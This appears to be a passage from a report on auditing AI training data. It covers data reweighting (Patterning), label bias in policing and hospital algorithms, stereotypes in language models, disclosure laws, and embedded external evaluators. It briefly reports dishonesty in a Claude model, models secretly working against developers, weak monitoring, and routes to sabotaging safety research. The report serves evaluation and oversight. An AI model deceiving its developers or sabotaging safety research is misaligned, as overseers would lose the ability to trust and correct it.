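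The experiment also shows how much adding about 1% more training data can change a model's behaviour. People who tamper with training data can exploit the same sensitivity, and they may need to add or alter only a small amount.

### What a filter can keep out

Developers can also filter pretraining data to keep a model from learning dangerous facts, such as how to make a weapon. The experiment on alignment pretraining was meant to improve behaviour instead. Adding good examples is a reasonable way to do that, because a model can know how AI systems deceive people and still behave honestly. But good examples don't remove a dangerous fact, and the model could still reveal it if someone persuaded it to ignore its safeguards.

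Filtering deals with this more directly, because a model cannot repeat facts it never learned. But a filter controls only what the model learns during that training. A user can paste the missing material into a conversation, a search tool can retrieve it, and anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model on it. A capable model may also use the ordinary science left in the training data to work out some of the missing material. Removing that science too would make the model less useful to students and researchers, much as removing the business training made Opus 4.8 a worse negotiator.

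### Calculating which data to change

In the alignment pretraining experiment, the researchers guessed what kind of data would help, then trained models to test the guess. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) instead choose a change they want inside the network and try to calculate what data should produce it.

They first need a number that describes a part of the network. To get one, they let that part's weights wander a little from their trained values, keep all the other weights fixed, and record how much the error rises on average. Call this number μ. They then estimate its susceptibility, χ, which is how fast μ changes as a certain kind of example counts for more in training. With several parts and several kinds of example, χ becomes a table, and a small change Δh in the weighting of the examples has the effect

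Δμ ≈ χ·Δh

To find the data for a wanted change in μ, they run the equation in reverse:

Δh = χ⁺·Δμ

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the table, which gives the smallest change in the data that produces the desired shift in μ. Suppose there is one part and two kinds of text, with susceptibilities of 3 and 1. To raise μ by 1, the formula increases the weight of the first kind by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. If none of the available text affects the part, no reweighting can change it.

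Wang and Murfet tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters. Models like this one develop an "induction circuit", a group of components that continues repeated phrases. After text containing "the cat", for example, it helps the model predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. The calculation identified the words in the training text most closely tied to this circuit. Wang and Murfet then chose four weightings for those words and trained four models with each weighting.

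The circuit almost entirely failed to form when the words had no weight in training, and it formed sooner when they had two or four times their usual weight. Models trained with the fourfold weight often had three copying components, while ordinary models typically had one.

In a second experiment, the training data fit both a right rule and a wrong one, as in Pomerleau's problem with the grass. The task was to tell correctly nested brackets, such as (()()), from incorrect ones. Wang and Murfet left out of the training data every string that, like ))((, has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is nested incorrectly. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting the brackets, and only testing it on the missing strings would show which rule it had learned.

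The theory they use predicts which rule is more likely. Each solution has a "learning coefficient" λ, which measures how precisely training has to set the weights for the solution to work. If solutions A and B fit *n* examples equally well, then roughly

P(A) / P(B) ≈ n^(λ_B − λ_A)

If there are 1,000 examples and B's λ is higher than A's by 1, solution A is about 1,000 times as likely as solution B. The formula describes an idealised kind of learning, and Wang and Murfet acknowledge that its match with ordinary training is still a hypothesis.

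The researchers therefore tried to favour one rule by looking for examples that would raise λ for the other. They measured 30 trained networks and found two useful types of string. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for an extra pair of closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have one extra pair of either bracket and tend to close brackets before opening them. Both rules reject both types, so the added examples do not directly indicate which rule is right.

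The researchers trained 100 new networks on each version of the data. A network that checks the nesting should get nearly all the missing strings right, and one that counts brackets should get nearly all of them wrong.

| Training data | Average accuracy on the missing strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31% |
| More "almost nested" strings | 0.4% |
| More "almost equal" strings | 50% |

With more "almost nested" strings, all 100 networks learned to count brackets, as the calculation had predicted. The "almost equal" strings pushed training towards the correct rule, but less strongly. They were meant to do this by raising λ for counting, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for nesting. Wang and Murfet think this may have happened because their formula describes tiny changes to the data, while the changes they made were large. Influence functions go wrong for the same reason when someone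 removes an unusual example.

A developer who knew about the two rules could have fixed the problem more simply by adding correctly labelled strings like ))((. Patterning would be more useful where nobody can write or label the examples that distinguish a good rule from a bad one. But the calculation for the brackets relied on networks that had already learned each rule, and on a test that distinguished them. Nobody yet has equivalent models or an equivalent test for a fault like dishonesty in a large language model.

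### Why a correction can work without an explanation

Patterning uses measurements from inside the network, but most successful corrections have not needed them. Tice and colleagues changed the training data, trained the models and counted bad answers. Murray and colleagues did much the same with Tulu 3's false denials. Comparing models in this way can show that a change works even if nobody knows why, as in a drug trial.

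This weakens part of the black-box objection, since a developer can correct a network without understanding it. The developer does need a way to measure the fault and enough computing power to train the network again, which can be expensive. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 processor-hours to train, or more than two years on a single high-end graphics processor, and commercial models are often far larger.

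Understanding how a model works internally would still help developers predict what else a correction will change. Anthropic could measure the dishonesty in Opus 4.7 without reading its weights, but nobody could tell from the weights which useful skills depended on the same training. Developers can only test for side effects they think of, and they have to repeat the tests for every new model.

A correction also depends on knowing what the right behaviour is. The three points were easy to fix because we assumed that the 6 was a mistake. From the data alone, we could not tell whether (3, 6) was a mistake or the only accurate measurement.

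## What can a data audit show when the data itself is biased?

An auditor cannot find an error by comparing records with other records that contain the same error. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. This test shows whether the model has learned the patterns in the records, but not whether the records are right.

### Two districts

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a year. Two-thirds of the city's patrols go to North, where police detect 40 offences, and one-third go to South, where they detect 20. A developer sets aside half of these 60 records and trains a model on the rest. The model rates North as twice as risky as South. The held-out records also contain about twice as many offences from North, so the model passes its test. The model is wrong because the records leave out the 140 offences that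 police did not detect. An auditor could read all 60 records and find no errors, because every recorded offence took place.

What happens next depends on how the police use the ratings. Suppose detections are proportional to patrols, so that if every patrol went to one district, the police would detect 60 offences there and none in the other. The developer retrains the model each year on all the records so far.

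| Records by the end of | Patrols follow the records in proportion | All patrols go to the top-rated district |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 40 North, 20 South (2:1) | 40 North, 20 South (2:1) |
| Year 2 | 80 North, 40 South (2:1) | 100 North, 20 South (5:1) |
| Year 3 | 120 North, 60 South (2:1) | 160 North, 20 South (8:1) |

The false 2:1 ratio persists if patrols are assigned in proportion to the records, and it grows if they all go to the top-rated district. Either way, each new year of records seems to confirm the error, so collecting more data makes people more confident in it.

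Surveying residents about crime would reveal the error. Splitting the patrols equally for a year would too, since police would then detect 30 offences in each district.

### Where the bias comes from

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) objects to the phrase "biased data" because it treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it. The phrase covers at least four different faults, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

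Some datasets contain the wrong mix of people. *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) cites a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that facial-analysis datasets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people and that models made far more errors on dark-skinned women. An auditor can find this fault by counting the people in each group, provided the data has skin-tone labels and the auditor knows whom the model will serve.

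A dataset can include the right people and still contain inaccurate measurements of them. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are not equally accurate for all racial groups, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*. A hospital's database may exactly match the devices' readings and still be systematically wrong for some patients.

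Other outcomes are missing from the data, like those of the rejected applicants left out of the lender's table. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. An auditor cannot solve it by reading the records more carefully, because the missing outcomes never happened.

Finally, a record may be accurate but reflect an injustice. If employers have long underpaid one group, its members do have lower incomes, and some will find it harder to repay a loan. More accurate measurement would not change those figures. Whether a lender should hold them against an applicant is a moral and legal question.

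### Predictive policing

The two districts simplify a problem that researchers have studied in real software. PredPol is a commercial program that Los Angeles and other American cities have used to decide where to send officers. As Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explain in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, it assumes that crimes, like earthquakes, have aftershocks. The predicted rate in an area at time *t* is

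λ(t) = μ + Σ θω·e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is a background rate, each *tᵢ* is the time of an earlier recorded incident, θ sets how strong the aftershocks are, and ω sets how quickly they fade. Since the formula uses only recorded incidents, it predicts where police will record crime, which may not be where most crime happens.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran this algorithm on the Oakland police department's records of drug crimes. HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), Lum's summary of the study, reports that the algorithm would have sent officers almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighbourhoods, where police had already recorded most of the drug crime. To check the records, Lum and Isaac needed an estimate that did not come from the police, so they combined public health data on who uses drugs with census data on who lives where. They found that drug use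 was probably spread much more widely across the city than recorded drug crime.

Their comparison assumes that people commit drug crimes where they live. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, also noted that the study did not examine predictions that PredPol had given to a police force. The study is good evidence of what the algorithm does with lopsided records, but not of how much harm the algorithm did in any city.

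Ensign and colleagues used an urn model to work out why the predictions go wrong. For example, an urn might start with 40 red balls for North and 20 black balls for South. Each day an officer draws a ball, visits the district it represents and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting numbers. With 40 and 20, that value averages two-thirds and falls between about 54% and 78% in 95% of cases. However long the process runs, the share is very unlikely to settle near one half, which would reflect the equal crime rates.

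Unequal rates make matters worse. Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a visit to North and an 11% chance in South, and visits each equally often. The next recorded crime then comes from North with probability

0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11) ≈ 47.6%

This is slightly less than North's 50% share of the visits, so North's share of the records falls, and so does its share of future visits. The same happens at every later step. Ensign and colleagues prove that South eventually gets all the patrols, although it has only slightly more crime.

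Ensign and colleagues also simulated two Oakland areas using the estimates of drug use. An allocation that matched those estimates would have sent 56.7% of officers to the busier area, but the urn model sent them all there. Including crimes that residents report reduces the problem, because reports can come from places without a patrol. If reported crimes count as much as those officers discover, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of the officers, much closer to 56.7%. That result assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the true rate, and the researchers acknowledge that residents do not.

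They propose that the program discard a larger share of officers' discoveries in districts that officers visit more often. In the example, North receives two-thirds of the patrols, so the program keeps only one-third of its 40 records, or about 13. It keeps two-thirds of South's 20, which is also about 13. In simulations, this brought PredPol's predictions close to the right ratio on average without any changes inside the program, though the predictions remained noisy. But the correction requires a record of where patrols went, and it assumes that officers find crime equally easily in both places. If officers search more people per visit in North, the corrected data will still make North look worse.

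### Health costs and health needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known audit of a biased label. It examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as additional nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover about 200 million people a year. The study used the program's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the extra care, and doctors considered others above the 55th for it.

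The program was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but the label it was trained to predict was the future cost of their care. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care the following year cost $35,541 per Black patient and $34,059 per white patient. An auditor who compared the scores with held-out costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

Obermeyer and colleagues also had the patients' diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. With *R* for the score and *Y* for an outcome, they checked whether

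E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

which means that patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their race. This was roughly true of cost but not of illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients with a given score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

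The two results are compatible because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. For the same number of chronic conditions, a Black patient's care cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and doctors' biases. A model that predicted cost perfectly would therefore still underestimate Black patients' needs.

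Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how much a better label would help. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, so no real model could match it. For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new models on the same kind of information with different labels.

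| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The change also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants to save money. The label is one of the recorded choices that Kleinberg and colleagues wanted auditors to examine, and in this case it accounted for most of the problem.

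The audit succeeded because the hospital had measured illness separately from cost. That measure still depended partly on access to care, because a doctor has to see patients to diagnose them. Black patients made fewer outpatient visits, so counts of diagnoses probably understate how ill they were. The blood tests are useful because they depend less on a doctor's judgement, although patients still have to come in for them.

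### Why deleting race does not help

The hospital program did not use race, and PredPol's makers point out that theirs doesn't either. But other columns can stand in for race, just as tenancy could stand in for moving house in the lender's table. *The Challenges of Machine Learning and Their Economic Implications* gives the example of postcodes and incomes, which are strongly correlated with ethnicity in the United States.

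Even weak clues can identify a person's group if there are many of them. Suppose two groups are equally large and a table has nine columns, each of which indicates the right group 70% of the time, independently of the others. The group indicated by most of the columns will be correct about 90% of the time. An auditor who deleted the most obvious proxy would still leave eight others in the table.

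Removing every proxy from the hospital's data would not have corrected the label, which would still have been cost. Deleting race from the hospital's files would also have made the audit impossible, because nobody could have compared Black and white patients with the same score. Keeping group membership in a separate file for auditors, as the lender did, is safer.

Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to which columns to remove when the label is biased. In the policing example, the district helps to predict recorded offences but not actual ones. Deleting it would make the model worse at predicting held-out records and better at predicting actual offences, so a developer who trusted the held-out test would put the column back. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* re-examines the hospital case with this problem of choosing inputs in mind.

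### When fairness criteria conflict

An auditor who has accurate data must still decide what counts as fair. Suppose a lender refuses applicants it expects to default. In group A, 50 of 100 applicants would default, compared with 20 of 100 in group B. The lender's model identifies 80% of the defaulters in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after an adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants refused | 50 | 20 | 32 |
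| Refused applicants who would have defaulted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Good applicants wrongly refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |

At first, refusals are equally likely to be correct in both groups, but the lender is four times as likely to refuse a good applicant in group A as one in group B. It can equalise those rates by refusing 12 more good applicants in group B, after which only half of its refusals there are correct. It could also refuse fewer people in group A, but would then catch fewer of that group's defaulters.

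The conflict follows from arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group that would default, *s* the share of defaulters the lender catches, and *v* the share of refusals that are correct. The share of good applicants wrongly refused is then

s · p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v

If *s* and *v* are the same for two groups but *p* differs, this share must also differ, unless the lender makes no wrong refusals. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter, therefore warns against treating any single test as proof of fairness. Obermeyer and colleagues also acknowledged the conflict and chose the comparison closest to the program's purpose.

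Biased records can make such a conflict appear where none exists. If group A's 50 defaults partly reflect how strictly the lender chased late payments in that group, the true default rates may be closer together, and both criteria may be possible to satisfy. An auditor cannot determine from the lender's file alone whether this is the case.

### Bias from the design of the model

Hooker argues that too many researchers treat bias as a fault in the data alone. Most training procedures reduce the average error, and the developer's choices affect which examples the model gets wrong. For instance, networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so a developer who stops training early may harm groups that appear less often in the data.

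Compression has a similar effect. Developers often shrink a finished network by pruning it, which removes some of its weights, or by quantizing it, which stores the weights less precisely. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi et al., 2020) found that compression barely changed overall accuracy but caused many more errors on a small set of examples, often ones with underrepresented features. If a group makes up 5% of the test data and accounts for all the new errors, a one-point fall in overall accuracy means a 20-point fall for that group.

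Such harm can be avoided. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that, with suitable pruning methods and some further training, networks can lose up to 90% of their weights without becoming more biased. This supports Hooker's wider point, because the outcome depends on how developers compress the model as well as on the data.

Hooker also looks at design for a practical reason: developers can rebalance a dataset only if they know which groups to protect and have labels for them, and few collections of images or text have such labels. Compression can even help with an audit, because people can compare a network's answers before and after compression and start by examining the examples where the answers differ, without any group labels.

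But design changes cannot correct a label that measures the wrong thing. A different pruning method would not have turned the hospital's cost predictions into predictions of illness. An auditor has to check both the data and the finished model's errors on each group.

### Bias in language models

A language model's training text has no single label like health cost, but researchers can measure which associations the model learns from it. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures them in more than 780 saved versions of small open models. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as whether Italians are lazy or diligent. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

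In a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the scores rose most sharply in about the first 7% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. Yahia and colleagues then counted how often the words in each test sentence occurred together in samples of the training text. Models tended to prefer stereotypes whose words occurred together unusually often. This correlation appeared early and lasted through post-training, which suggests an auditor could find some sources of bias by searching the pretraining data.

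Removing those sources is harder. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained on 25 mixtures of data. Leaving out text from Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Ten models trained on the same data with different random seeds had similar overall scores, yet their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. Some categories have fewer than 100 questions, so a few answers can change a score noticeably. Still, the differences between these ten models fit Hooker's argument, because nobody could have predicted them from the data.

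Post-training can make a model look less biased than it is. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to match names or words to attributes and then to say whether they agreed with the stereotype. The models mostly rejected stereotypes when asked directly but reproduced them in the matching task. In experiments with Llama models, post-training greatly reduced explicit bias but left implicit bias about the same.

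In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) reported a larger effect when they compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. On direct questions, the model's agreement with negative stereotypes about Black people fell from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the share of stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be neutral).

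Sun and colleagues think post-training made the model treat "black" as a colour in ambiguous questions, which did not trigger its safeguards. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a sentence about race, and the stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. But the same evidence could also mean that some of the increase to 91.4% concerns colours and not people, since revolvers are often black and many English phrases link the colour with bad things. Consistent with this, when the test used names associated with Black and white people, the post-trained 70B model chose the stereotyped pairing only 38.5% of the time.

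In more recent models, stereotyping still varies by task. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) at Enkrypt AI tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They conclude that models resist stereotypes in explicit questions and reproduce them in indirect ones, but their figures only partly support this. When asked outright to choose between groups for a role or resource, the models refused 16.1% of the time, and 98% of the answers they did give were stereotyped. In the less direct task of sentence completion, they refused 9.7% of the time, and 81.5% of their answers were stereotyped. Haiku 4.5 did resist stereotypes when judging which of two scenarios was more plausible, choosing the stereotyped one only 15.6% of the time.

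Their results on refusals are clearer. When asked to fill in which Indian caste fitted a description, models refused 8.7% of the time if the description was negative, but only 1.0% if it was positive. When they answered, they nearly always gave the stereotyped caste. A model that does this may merely know the stereotype, as most people who grew up with it do, but the results show that refusals are a poor measure of what a model has learned.

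Hiring tests come closer to measuring harm. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of CVs with names associated with different races. The direction of the bias reversed between older and newer generations of models. The associations in web text are unlikely to have reversed in so few years, so later training probably explains much of the change. If so, an auditor who looked only at pretraining data could have predicted the wrong direction for one of the generations. Names are also an imperfect signal of race, because employers, and perhaps models, may associate them with social class.

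Post-training can introduce biases of its own. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes asking 18 models to answer social surveys as people would. On questions about values, the simulated answers were usually kinder and more socially acceptable than people's real answers. In the Qwen2.5 family, post-training increased this bias in four of the five model sizes tested. Developers may want an assistant to be kind, but a researcher who uses it to simulate public opinion will get an overly favorable picture of the public.

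These findings make it risky to audit post-training data alone. An auditor might find thousands of examples that reject prejudice and conclude that developers had dealt with the problem, while associations from pretraining still affected less obvious tasks. The auditor also needs indirect tests of the finished model, and even those require deciding what an unbiased answer would be.

### Measurements from outside the data

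The hospital case supports Kleinberg and colleagues' view that bias can be easier to prove in an algorithm than in people. The bias was also easier to correct. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the maker of the hospital program, the company repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

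Doctors could override the program's scores, but they corrected little of its bias. Of the patients who joined the extra-care scheme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band would have made it 26.9%. Changing one label in the training data was more effective than relying on many doctors to each notice the problem.

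An audit can find such a fault without much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method on the same hospital problem and detected the bias in the cost label from 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available records. But the method relied on comparing cost with other recorded outcomes, including chronic conditions, so it could not have detected the bias if the file had contained only costs.

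Outside measurements are easier to get in some fields than in others. A city can survey residents or assign some patrols at random, and a lender can approve a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. A court, however, cannot safely release dangerous prisoners at random to see who reoffends. For language models, people disagree about the right measurement. A model that describes most nurses as women may match employment statistics but still reinforce a stereotype its developers want to avoid.

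Obermeyer and colleagues could also see the program's inputs, its scores and the outcome it was predicting, and could link them to patients' later health. Few outside researchers get this much access. Companies that sell predictive policing software have rarely published their raw data, which is one reason The Markup found so few independent studies of the software.

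## Can outsiders get the training data and check that it is the real data?

The public can usually read a summary of a commercial model's training data but not the data itself. Regulators and a few invited evaluators can see more, but they still depend on the developer to hand over the real data. Researchers have developed some ways to check whether it has.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring and lending.

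Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary, issued in July 2025, covers both pretraining and post-training. Developers name the large public datasets they used and describe licensed, user and synthetic data more generally. For web data, they list the domains that supplied the most content, usually the top 10%. They give the amount of text only as a range, and the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. New models have needed a summary since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The Commission can also demand confidential documentation of where the data came from and how the developer filtered it and checked it for bias.

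For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires developers to check their data for gaps and likely biases, and to state what the data are supposed to measure. The maker of the hospital program would have had to state that it used cost as a measure of health need. Article 74 gives national authorities full access to the training datasets where their work requires it, which is close to the record-keeping that Kleinberg and colleagues would require of firms. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the "digital omnibus", an amending law that the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the start to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

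California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary covers twelve items, including the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it takes trade secrets without compensation and unconstitutionally compels speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

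### What a summary leaves out

The audits described in earlier sections needed much more detail than the European template asks for.

| Finding | What the auditors needed | What the template gives the public |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images in LAION-5B | Hashes of individual images | The dataset's name, if it made up enough of the data |
| False denials by Tulu 3 | About 250 examples out of 940,000 | A general description of the post-training data |
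| A liking for owls passed on through numbers | A record of which model wrote the numbers | The name of that model, or some information about it |
| Dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7 | The business training and how it was scored | A general description at most |
| Bias in the hospital program | The label, the scores and separate measures of illness | Nothing, because it is not a general-purpose model |

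A summary is most useful when it points to something outsiders can examine. LAION-5B was public, so once people knew that Stable Diffusion had used parts of it, anyone could search it. Naming the model that generated synthetic data is useful for the same reason. A list of web domains is of very little use to an auditor, because it can show that a forum supplied a lot of text but not which posts passed the developer's filters.

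### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some of it, including information about training, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons apply to training data. A rival could copy a carefully built set of post-training examples, and an attacker who knew which websites a developer relied on would know where to plant misleading text.

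Privacy is another reason to withhold training data. The public dataset CommonPool included links to thousands of people's CVs, and a company that trains on its users' conversations could expose far more intimate material by publishing them. Copyright also discourages disclosure, because a list of the books a developer used may become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of about half a million books.

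Most of these reasons apply much less to an auditor bound by confidentiality, who could work on the developer's premises and take away only conclusions. A developer could also build a search index like OLMoTrace's and let auditors query it without copying the underlying text. Neither arrangement helps with the fear of being sued, so a developer that has used pirated books would still have a reason to keep auditors away.

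Outsiders can get the training data for fully open models. The Allen Institute publishes the data for OLMo, and EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on a public collection. Outsiders with enough computing power can repeat part of the training to check that the published data is the real data. Murray and colleagues could trace faults in Tulu 3, whose data is public, but not in Haiku. A hospital or government that needs an auditable model can choose an open one. But the most capable models are closed, and publishing training data creates problems of its own, as CommonPool and LAION-5B showed.

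### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is inadequate because some recent incidents arose much earlier in development.

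Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, roughly the internal access its employees have. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, by the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), lists the company's examples of what it still withholds: customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture. Training data is not among them, and Anthropic presents this kind of access as its response to being unable to publish training information. METR can therefore probably examine at least some training data, but Anthropic has not explicitly promised this. If the company treats users' conversations as customer data, any that it trained on may be off limits.

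METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories. The company decides what falls into those categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but a report on training data would probably face similar cuts, and readers would have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they could not see.

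Seeing the evidence can change an evaluator's conclusions. METR had earlier reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under more restrictive terms. According to 春夏冬, the unpublished version contained real examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitors had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested, and that two routes to sabotaging safety research were more dangerous.

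OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that assessors may receive "training and evaluation data", depending on what each assessment needs. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

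| Evaluator | Access related to training data |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Not named either way; customer data excluded |
| Apollo at OpenAI | "Relevant training data" and records of changes to training |
| METR at OpenAI | Recorded attempts and saved versions of the model from the largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs |
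| Goodfire at OpenAI | Mainly the model's internals |

Transcripts from reinforcement learning are valuable, as Anthropic's own review of Opus 4.8 showed. But these terms do not guarantee a search of the whole pretraining dataset, and OpenAI controls how far each assessment goes. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can ask for more access during their six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

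Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. One of their questions is whether training gives models an incentive to subvert human control. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that outside researchers are concerned Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), OpenAI calls Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation.

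If Apollo is right, it could find nothing wrong in the data it sees and still know little about the model, because a problem might come from another stage of training. Broader access would help, but evaluators would still need a way to check that the files they received were the ones the developer used.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Outsiders can sometimes test a claim about training data by questioning the model. Membership inference asks whether a particular text was in the data. Training makes a model better at predicting the texts it learns from, so those texts should surprise it less than similar texts it has never seen. A common measure of surprise is perplexity. For a text of *L* tokens, w₁ to w_L, it is

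PPL = exp[−(1/L) · Σ log p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁)]

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. A low perplexity alone is weak evidence that the model was trained on a text, because some texts, such as standard legal clauses, are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. The tester has to compare the text's perplexity with that of similar texts that were definitely not in the training data.

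Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, turn this comparison into a test with a known rate of false accusations. They split a long document into pieces and combine several measures of predictability into one score for each piece. They then calculate *p*, which is roughly the share of pieces from known outside documents that score at least as high. With *J* pieces, the document's overall score is

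T = (1/J) · Σ cot(π·pⱼ)

The cotangent is very large when *p* is close to zero, and it is zero when *p* is one half. This matters because a model may have memorized only one passage of a long paper. Suppose a paper has eight pieces, seven with a *p* of 0.5 and one with a *p* of 0.001. The average *p* is 0.44, which looks ordinary. But the cotangent for the unusual piece is about 318, so *T* is about 40. If the pieces were independent, an outside document would score that high less than 1% of the time.

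Pieces of the same document are not independent, so Niu and colleagues also score a separate set of *n* outside documents and count how many of them do at least as well as the suspect:

p = (1 + number scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 outside documents, the lowest possible *p* is 0.01. An auditor who wants stronger evidence needs more documents that the developer certainly did not use.

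The table shows how well this worked on three models whose training data the researchers knew. Guessing would again give 0.5 in the last column.

| Documents | Caught at 1% false alarms | Chance of ranking the training document higher |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers in pretraining | 15.6% | 0.755 |
| Synthetic texts in fine-tuning | 15.2% | 0.848 |
| Medical questions and answers in fine-tuning | 53.5% | 0.970 |

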